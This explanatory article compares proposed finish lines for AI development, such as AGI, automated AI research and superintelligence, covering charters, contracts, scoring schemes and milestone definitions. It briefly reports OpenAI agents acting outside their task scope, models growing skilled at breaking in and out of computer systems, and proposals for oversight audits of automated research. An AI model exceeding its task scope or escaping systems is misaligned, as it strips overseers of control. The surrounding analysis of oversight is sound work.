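# What counts as a finish line for AI development: human-level AI, automated AI research and superintelligence

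## What an end point for AI development is and who uses one

An end point for AI development is a state of AI that someone treats as the goal of the work, the point where a race is won, or the point to stop. The best-known candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still listed building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as a goal.

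Brockman's belief and his company's goal can both be true under OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI research may be part of the work that "most" leaves out, so automating it could take another eighteen months even if AI already does most cognitive work as well as people do. When Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased the charter for Fortune's readers, "most" became "all". Under that wording the belief and the goal contradict each other, because AI research is economically valuable work.

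### Three families, and the argument that links them

Most proposed end points for AI development fall into three groups. Human-level AI, usually called AGI, is measured against ordinary people and the work they do. AI research automation is measured against one occupation, that of designing, building and testing further AI systems. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed at book length.

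The argument that ties these end points together comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good therefore expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

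In Good's order, superintelligence comes first and automated research follows, because a machine that is better than humans at everything is also better at research. But the loop only requires a machine that can design machines, not one that also surpasses the best human lawyer or poet. A system that could do AI research and little else would start the same process and produce superintelligence. This is why research automation is treated as a separate family of end points. It could arrive before AGI if AGI is defined demandingly, or well after AGI if the definition is lenient, since an AI that only equals the median adult would be no use in an AI laboratory.

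Starting the loop also doesn't guarantee an explosion. If improvements get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, progress slows down even with machines in charge of it. OpenAI writes that as automation spreads, the tasks machines do worst take up more of researchers' time and hold up everything else, and that computing power also limits progress. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time by an AI agent) for every human workday, but the company does not expect overall progress to keep pace with such figures. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research and still be some distance from superintelligence. Good's proviso about docility is also unresolved, since OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems that build their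 own successors.

### Goal, milestone, threshold, winning post

People also use end points for different purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from hearing one purpose and assuming another.

A goal is a state that someone is trying to bring about, such as OpenAI's automated researcher. A milestone is a state on the way to a goal. Reaching it shows how much progress has been made but doesn't oblige anyone to act. An example is OpenAI's "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this milestone.

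A threshold has a stated consequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets safety precautions according to the risks a model presents, includes a "critical" level for cyber capability. As Forlini explains it, a model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws without human oversight, under the right conditions. On 7 August 2026 preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level led OpenAI to confine the model to higher-security research environments. In the following week the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI for any of this to happen. (The restriction covered one class of model, and increased use by other models made up about 85 percent of the fall, so the effect on total computing was small.)

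A winning post is a point after which one competitor's rivals cannot catch up. Unlike a company's goal or a regulator's threshold, it cannot be created by declaring it, and people can be wrong about whether a lead is permanent. The usual reason for believing that such a point exists comes from Good's argument. If the first ultraintelligent machine improves its successors faster than rival teams of people can work, its owner stays ahead. This conclusion needs extra premises about secrecy, computing power and how close behind the rivals are, none of which follows from the claim that machines can design machines.

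One state of AI can serve several of these purposes at once. AGI was the goal in OpenAI's charter and, for years, a trigger in its contract with Microsoft. By the time of the Astra launch, the contract no longer had that trigger. Brockman said so when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his remarks from The New Stack.

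### Who uses a definition, and for what

A developer that sets itself a goal can define it loosely. The goal has to give researchers a direction and attract money and staff, and a loose definition may do this better than a precise one, which can turn out to describe the wrong target. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch, and OpenAI seems to have managed without a precise definition. The developer still needs some way to tell whether it is getting closer, which is presumably why OpenAI set a date for its research intern and described the job it would do.

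A loosely defined end point can cost the parties to a contract money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the best-documented case. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when it had. According to a December 2024 press report based on documents OpenAI had given investors, the test was whether systems could generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could apply that test, but it measures earnings, so a fairly dull product with a large market might pass it. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Revenue-share payments would run until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research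 methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Six months later the companies dropped the AGI trigger. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) published in April, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how good its definition was, but two companies with billions of dollars at stake and strong reasons to get the wording right ended up choosing a fixed date instead.

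Forecasters need a question whose answer doesn't depend on who checks it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out in a 2026 essay against the term AGI that serious people claimed it had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Some of this must be disagreement about technology, but much of it could be about definitions. Toner explains that AI capabilities are jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in neighbouring ones. If they had risen evenly, every reasonable definition of AGI would have been met at about the same time. Because progress is jagged, the definitions can be met years apart, and two forecasters who expect exactly the same future can give different years for AGI.

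A safety team needs a narrower end point, one that shows when a model can do a particular kind of damage, preferably before the model does it. General intelligence is a poor guide to that. Missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, so it makes sense to act on suspicion, as OpenAI did on 7 August when the evidence was still preliminary. Toner advises people who predict a sudden change to name the capability that would cause it and say why, and this advice suits a safety team well. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them for energy or chips.

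Governments face the hardest version of this problem, because their definition has to bind companies that did not choose it and may gain from reading it narrowly. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that some official strategies already refer to AGI and that the choice of definition could change how they apply. Pei Wang, another computer scientist, thinks it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions in use. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, the American review of models before release is voluntary and the European Union has no check before release. A government that wanted to act before release would need a definition that its officials could apply to an unreleased model.

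### What a usable definition has to fix

For any of these users, a definition has to settle seven things: the comparison class (the people the system is measured against), the range of tasks, the level and reliability of performance, the degree of autonomy, the cost and speed, the test conditions, and the certifier (the person or body with authority to declare that a system has met the definition). How precisely each must be specified depends on the user. If a definition leaves one out, each reader makes their own assumption about it.

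Good compared his machine with the cleverest person in every field. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023 that includes a much lower standard. Its "emerging AGI" level covers systems that equal or slightly beat an unskilled person across a wide range of nonphysical tasks, and ChatGPT already qualified.

The range of tasks AGI is expected to cover has changed over the decades. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposed test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Even the DeepMind scale, which its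 lead author Meredith Ringel Morris presents as practical and empirical, leaves open which tasks to test, how many a system must handle to count as general, and how to establish the human baseline.

It is easy to confuse whether a system can do a task at all with how well and how reliably it does it. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026). A researcher looking for the first sign of a new ability would probably say that Astra can use a computer, but an office manager who wants to leave it alone with the payroll would not.

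OpenAI's milestone, the intern, and its goal, the automated researcher, differ in autonomy. The intern works on tasks that people give it, while the automated researcher could set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) reports, though OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's current agents completed successfully over six months involved at least one human intervention, so whether they count as successes depends on whether the definition requires the AI to work alone.

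Cost and speed matter to a definition based on economic value because it invites comparison with a wage. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cost about $30 per task on one reasoning test in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in another mode. A model that can solve a problem at the higher price may have no practical use for similar problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman argues for counting the price per finished task instead of the price per unit of text. This seems right, since a model with a low price per unit of text is no longer cheap if it needs dozens of retries to finish a task.

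Who certifies a milestone matters even when everyone is honest, because whoever makes the claim usually also picks the evidence. OpenAI judged for itself that it had reached the intern milestone. For AGI, Brockman gave his own opinion and left the verdict on Astra to users. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work. Because it measures such work, GDPval is the test closest to the wording of OpenAI's charter. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but an outside certifier could have asked for the GDPval score.

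People who agree on whom to compare an AI with, which tasks to use and what score it needs can still disagree about whether it has reached the end point if they haven't specified the test conditions. Suppose two people agree that a system handles unfamiliar problems at a human level once it scores 95 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI agent in game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. One person finds that Astra scored 99.9 percent, and the other finds that it scored 62.7 percent. Both scores are real. According to Business Standard, the higher one comes from a harness (the software around a model in a test) that let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The lower one comes from the standard harness, which erases that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The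 first person can reasonably object that human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The second can reasonably reply that a score from a special harness can't be used to compare one company's model with another's. They could have avoided this disagreement by specifying the harness along with the score.

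## Defining human-level AI

Each of the best-known definitions of human-level AI leaves open something that a usable definition has to settle. Some measure the work that machines can do, while others measure the state of the economy or the mental abilities of a person.

### Jobs and the economy

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage in which he says that AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" to pass, and that the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress. Nilsson's lecture slides from 2008 give housekeeping cleaner as an example, alongside financial examiner and computer programmer, so a system without a body can't pass. MIRI,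 a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared several definitions in 2013 and ranked this one as more demanding than a test in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

A "fraction of jobs" can mean several things. For example, an economy might have 80 cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year and 20 programmers who each earn $180,000. A machine that could do all of the programming but none of the cleaning could do half of the occupations, a fifth of the jobs, and 60 percent of the work measured by pay.

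The word "most" causes the same problem in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". The imaginary machine does most of the work if work is measured by pay, but nowhere near most if it is measured by number of workers. In other respects the charter asks for more than Nilsson did, since the machine has to outperform people and be highly autonomous, but it doesn't specify which people. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that company definitions of this kind could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of everybody. They compare OpenAI's wording with Google's, which asks for at least human capability at most *cognitive* tasks, and with a definition described by Microsoft's AI chief, which asks for human performance at *all* tasks. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition from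 the charter, describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" without mentioning work or money. A system could be smarter than most people and still do worse than them at most jobs because it can't visit a client or lift a patient.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the charter's definition describes the state of the world, so testing an isolated system for it in a laboratory is a category error. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people should or will allow this, in which case AI can't do the job regardless of its abilities.

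They add that the standard set by workers keeps changing, because people shift to tasks that machines haven't taken over, and automated tasks lose value. In the imaginary economy, if the machine makes programming cheap and programmers' pay drops to $100,000, programming is worth $2 million a year out of $4.4 million, or 45 percent. A machine that did "most" of the work last year then no longer does, although it has not become any worse. A definition can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and wages in a base year, but it then gradually becomes a test of whether machines could run the economy of the past.

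"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine is really intelligent, but anyone who waits for the economic effect will recognize it late. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year and was remarkable because it continued for decades. The definition is therefore useful to economic historians but not to safety teams, who need to act before the effect is clear.

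Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has a definition that somebody could check sooner. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes an "Economic Turing Test" if it performs a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. AI becomes transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This definition has a threshold, a rule for counting jobs and a judge with money at stake, which is more than the charter offers. It leaves open how much the agent may cost to run and how long the trial should last, and a short trial may not reveal whether the agent learns from its mistakes. The definition also doesn't depend on AI's economic effects. The imaginary programming machine, which can do 60 percent of the work by pay, would qualify as transformative before any firm had replaced a programmer.

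### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's scale, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues set out in *Levels of AGI* (2023), is a grid with performance relative to people on one axis and generality on the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the upper levels: "competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. At each level, a system is either narrow or general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is a virtuoso narrow AI. The general systems of 2024 were only at the "emerging" level, below "competent". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adapts the grid, specifies that a general system must also be able to learn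 new skills.

Morris rates autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. This avoids a problem with the charter, which makes high autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Under that definition, a company can stay short of AGI indefinitely by having a person approve every step, however capable the system is. On Morris's two scales, the same system could be rated an expert AGI that its owners use as a tool, so a regulator can see both its capability and its autonomy.

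Comparison with skilled adults sets a high standard because each task is judged only against people who can do it, such as people who can translate or prepare tax returns. A "competent" general system therefore matches a typical practitioner in most fields at once, which no human does.

It is less clear how to rate a system that is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) bases a system's level on its *minimum* performance across tasks, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary requires a percentile on *most* tasks. A system that reaches the 95th percentile on 60 tasks and the 20th percentile on another 40 would be an expert under the "most tasks" rule but not even competent under the minimum rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also find the choice between "narrow" and "general" too crude, and they propose five degrees of generality based on the number and variety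 of tasks a system masters. That helps, but a generous list of tasks can still move a system up a level.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more quantitative. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It bases the required abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of these into narrow ones. The paper weights ten broad abilities at 10 percent each and calls a system AGI when it scores 100 percent.

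A grader gives points for the narrow abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: four for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared, scored seven, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation, which here means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. The full results for GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4 follow.

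| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

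The total is an average. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the shares of the available points that a system earns in each domain, the score is

0.1 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀).

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth scores 0.1 × (9 × 1 + 0) = 90 percent. A system that earns 90 percent of the points in every domain gets the same total, 0.1 × (10 × 0.9). If the zero is in long-term memory storage, the two would be very different to work with. The first system may be brilliant, but it can't retain anything it learns, so someone has to explain the job to it again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for every domain along with the total.

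A minimum would separate the two systems, since their weakest domains score 0 and 90 percent of the available points. But it can hide progress. The minimum is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though two years of rapid progress reduced the number of domains scoring zero from four to one. One compromise is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten shares. If nine domains score 100 percent and the tenth scores 10 percent, the ordinary average is 91 percent, the geometric mean about 79 percent and the minimum 10 percent. A single domain at zero still brings the geometric mean down to zero.

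*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) offers another way out, with a separate pass mark for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use. A system's result in a family is its worst result on any of the test batteries there, so it can't make up for poor memory with excellent mathematics. This forces the definer to say how much memory is enough, which is a better question than how many points memory should be worth. (The same scheme reserves the label AGI for systems that keep improving themselves without help, which no well-educated adult has to do.)

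Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is also a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 percent of the total and the other nine domains split the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51 percent. If memory storage were left out of the total, GPT-5 would score 63 percent.

A harder question is whether to give credit for workarounds. Current systems can make up for missing memory by keeping a lot of text in view at once or by searching a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to count tools. They imagine a stronger version of o3, which can search the web and run code, and count it as superhuman at chess because it can download a chess engine. An employer would probably side with them, since notes that work are as useful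 as memory, and people keep notes too. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has the abilities of a human mind should side with Hendrycks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory, the weights and the rule for adding up scores among the decisions that the psychological theory leaves to the tester. Memory storage is worth ten points, so two testers who disagree only about notes could publish totals up to ten points apart.

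Human tests may also not measure the same thing when a machine takes them. Writing for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that the designers of these tests assumed test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can recite the rules of algebra can usually count the people in a photograph, so examiners don't need to check, but they can't assume the same of a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with part of this by testing narrow abilities separately, including very easy ones, and by advising graders to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts also don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Those comparisons matter because a score of 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests represents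 someone who has mastered every tested dimension, and many well-educated adults would presumably score lower.

The published scores are also dated. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures from the 2025 table, but GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, and its score of 57 percent can't be used as the score for GPT-6 Astra.

### The case for dropping the target

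The table quantifies the jaggedness that Toner describes. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. A system that develops this way overtakes people at one ability after another, so there is no single moment when it matches them overall.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI isn't a milestone. The atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and because its use had immediate consequences. AGI, they argue, will have neither property. Definitions based on its impact can't be checked until the technology has spread through the economy. Definitions based on its inner workings, such as whether it truly understands or reasons, are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe, and machines keep passing the tests meant as proxies for them. Definitions based on behaviour end up as benchmarks, and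 developers then build systems that beat the benchmark without necessarily being useful. Businesses and governments therefore have no reason to do anything differently if a company announces AGI.

This last claim holds up rather well. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 didn't depend on whether it was AGI, and declaring AGI had consequences under the old Microsoft contract only because the two companies had written them in.

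Another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks weaker. They distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which people give to it or withhold. On this view no level of capability is a point of no return, because people can always keep AI as a tool under supervision. But a system that is good enough at breaking into computers can acquire access that nobody decided to give it, so for that skill capability and power are hard to separate. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and he expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had already taken actions outside the scope of their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is still a reason to monitor cyber capability rather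 than AGI.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should not aim for AGI. They say the shared word creates a false impression of agreement. Researchers who pursue a vague goal can fit almost any result to it afterwards, so experiments can no longer prove anyone wrong. Definitions of intelligence also contain judgements about which abilities are worth having, and people tend to present these as technical matters. Incentives then favour goals such as economic value, which the charter emphasises, and top benchmark scores over better ones. "Generality" lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for, and the people who will live with the tool, or who know the field it is meant for, have little say. The paper's authors want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one, and to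 let more people choose them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether a better definition of AGI would avoid these traps. They grant that Morris's levels avoid some of them, and they can't rule out that another definition will avoid the rest. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, partly because a single unifying goal conflicts with having many, and partly because the word has acquired a cultural weight that no definition can remove. OpenAI's president has called AGI a "spiritual concept", which suggests that they are right about the word. But these are mostly reasons not to pursue AGI, and much weaker reasons not to measure progress towards it. A labour ministry, for example, could want to know how close human-level AI is without wanting anyone to build it.

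People who keep the term "AGI" mostly want to measure progress toward it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that debates about AGI are unproductive because the term is vague, so they want a definition that people can check. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that policymakers struggle to govern a technology whose progress nobody can measure. The newsletter essay *Beyond the Turing Test* keeps the human-level standard but asks whether AI can hold down a job rather than whether it can think, which returns to Nilsson's approach.

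Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) suggests that machines' abilities look uneven only because people measure them against humans. Humans reason adaptably, but the skull limits how much they can store, so they would look uneven too if measured against a machine's strengths. This is a fair answer to the claim that an uneven system can't be intelligent. It is a weaker defence of human-level definitions, because it makes the human profile look like an arbitrary standard. According to the article, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and hardly anyone noticed, which is some evidence that people move the standard once a machine has met it.

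Pachocki thinks the comparison with people misses what matters, because an AI doesn't have to match every human capability to be very useful or very dangerous. It "just needs to surpass enough of them". Current training methods make uneven capabilities likely, because they generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. If he is right, an AI could do damage with its strongest skills before it meets a definition that requires even its weakest skills to reach human level. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept this, since they list AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can attack critical infrastructure as types separate from AGI, which may arrive before or after it. Pachocki still uses the term AGI, and the same essay names "a personal AGI" for everyone as one of OpenAI's three "north stars" without defining it.

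### What the definer has to choose

Someone who needs to act before a system is released has to define human-level AI by ability, because the economic effect doesn't exist yet. However, test results may predict that effect badly. A government planning unemployment insurance is concerned with the effect itself, and would do better to track wages and employment directly than to check whether a model has passed a test of inductive reasoning. Mann's hiring test falls between these two approaches, because it requires a working system and a willing employer but doesn't require the economy to have changed.

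The rule for combining scores on different skills should depend on what the definer is afraid of getting wrong. An average suits someone tracking progress, who wants a measure that ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4. Someone deciding whether a system can take over an entire job should look at the weakest skill the job requires, since a bookkeeper who forgets every client overnight can't do the job, however good their other skills are. Neither rule works for assessing danger, which should be judged by the system's strongest harmful skill.

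Whether a definition includes physical work can change the answer more than how it weights mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities that psychologists include in their model of human abilities, such as touch and smell, because they want to measure only the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which rates how closely AI systems reproduce human cognition, draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score. A system with a perfect mind and no body would score 100 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and 50 percent on that scale. Leaving out the body is reasonable for someone who cares about office work, but not for someone who wants to know when AI could do without people altogether, since that would also require AI to mine copper and repair power lines. In the imaginary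 economy, AI could meet a cognitive definition of human level while the 80 cleaners were still doing their jobs.

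## Defining AI that does its own research

Much of the appeal of automated AI research as an end point is that its definition has to cover only one occupation instead of a whole economy. People in that occupation do nearly all their work at a computer, so an AI system could automate it without being able to do physical work such as cleaning houses. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, assumes that the job consists largely of finding optimizations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use models. Much of this is software engineering, which current models are already quite good at. If the description is right, AI research may be among the first skilled occupations that machines take over.

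Automated research is also an attractive finish line because of its effect on later progress. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that scientific progress depends on the supply of minds, and that the human population grows slowly. Computers help, but they can't do every step of having a new idea and turning it into better computers, so the people who do the remaining steps limit the speed of progress. An AI that could do all the steps could make copies of itself, and the copies could look for cheaper ways to make more. Karnofsky wanted to discuss this without the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate about AGI, because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

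*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems already do a growing part of the research at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Whether it is close depends on what counts as full automation. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast of the time remaining by changing the definition. Some definitions are based on the share of the work that AI does, some on how well research would go without people, and others on how much faster it goes with AI.

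### The share of the work

Karnofsky's own definition sets the share at 100 percent. He calls the end point PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can do essentially everything people now have to do to speed up science and technology. This may be one system or many working together. PASTA is narrower than AGI because it doesn't have to do the work of lawyers or salespeople, but it covers more than AI research. A company whose models designed their own successors but couldn't develop a better solar panel would not have PASTA. The definition doesn't list the activities that must be automated, so it gives no way to tell how close anyone is.

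Economists who study automation usually start from a list of the tasks each job involves. The standard list for the United States is O\*NET, a database that covers about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher starts with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI researcher does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore wrote a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for problems, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping the models that customers use running reliably.

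Denain and his colleagues rate each task from 0 to 5 according to how far they think current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The task, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
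| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the results |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

To turn these ratings into a share of the work, someone has to choose the rating at which a task counts as automated, and that choice greatly affects the result. Anthropic, which uses the scale, put the share of its research that its model Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August 2026 and the share at "collaborates" or higher above 90 percent, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

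The share also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI can do five of them. If somebody splits one of those five into six smaller tasks, AI can now do ten out of fifteen, and the share has risen from 50 to 67 percent without any change in the AI. Epoch AI's rule is to split a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. But applying the rule requires a forecast, so people with different forecasts would end up with different lists.

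Denain and his colleagues call their ratings quite subjective. They also point out that the list describes research as people do it. People write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share findings in other ways, and then their skill at writing memos wouldn't matter. Future systems might even make progress in ways that don't resemble current research at all, in which case the ratings could stay low while AI improved quickly.

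### Independence from people

OpenAI defines its two research milestones mainly by the role that people still play. In October 2025 Sam Altman spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant" and, later, "a legitimate AI researcher", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The company's definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days but no success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten would arguably qualify. OpenAI describes the automated researcher more loosely, as a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A system that always works under supervision would stay at "leads" on Epoch's scale, however good its research was.

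In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) measures how independently an AI system changes itself. He scores how far it proposed the change, carried it out and checked the result without human help, then takes a weighted average of the three scores. With equal weights, a system that carries out and checks a change chosen by people scores two thirds, as does a system that chooses and carries out its own change but leaves the checking to people. These systems should be treated differently, because in the second case a person can still reject a bad change before anyone relies on it.

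That safeguard only works if the person understands what they are approving, and "leads" doesn't require this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI, and work on it stops if they can't. The audits are meant to protect oversight, but the idea would also improve the definitions, because approving a change hardly counts as human involvement if nobody responsible for it can explain it.

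Other definitions are based on what would happen if the people left, rather than on how they supervise the AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones of this kind. In August 2026 it described an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An AI can meet this definition while the engineers still contribute a lot. Suppose engineers and AI together produce 100 units of working software a month, AI alone would produce 60, and engineers alone would produce 50. The AI qualifies because the company would lose 40 percent of its output without the engineers but 50 percent without the AI.

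AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, as a system that can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete. This milestone adds "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The system must have as much research taste as a human research staff would have if every member were as skilled as its best, while using 1 percent of the company's computing power. It must also be able to do all the coding with another 5 percent. These limits matter because computing power used to run the system is unavailable for experiments.

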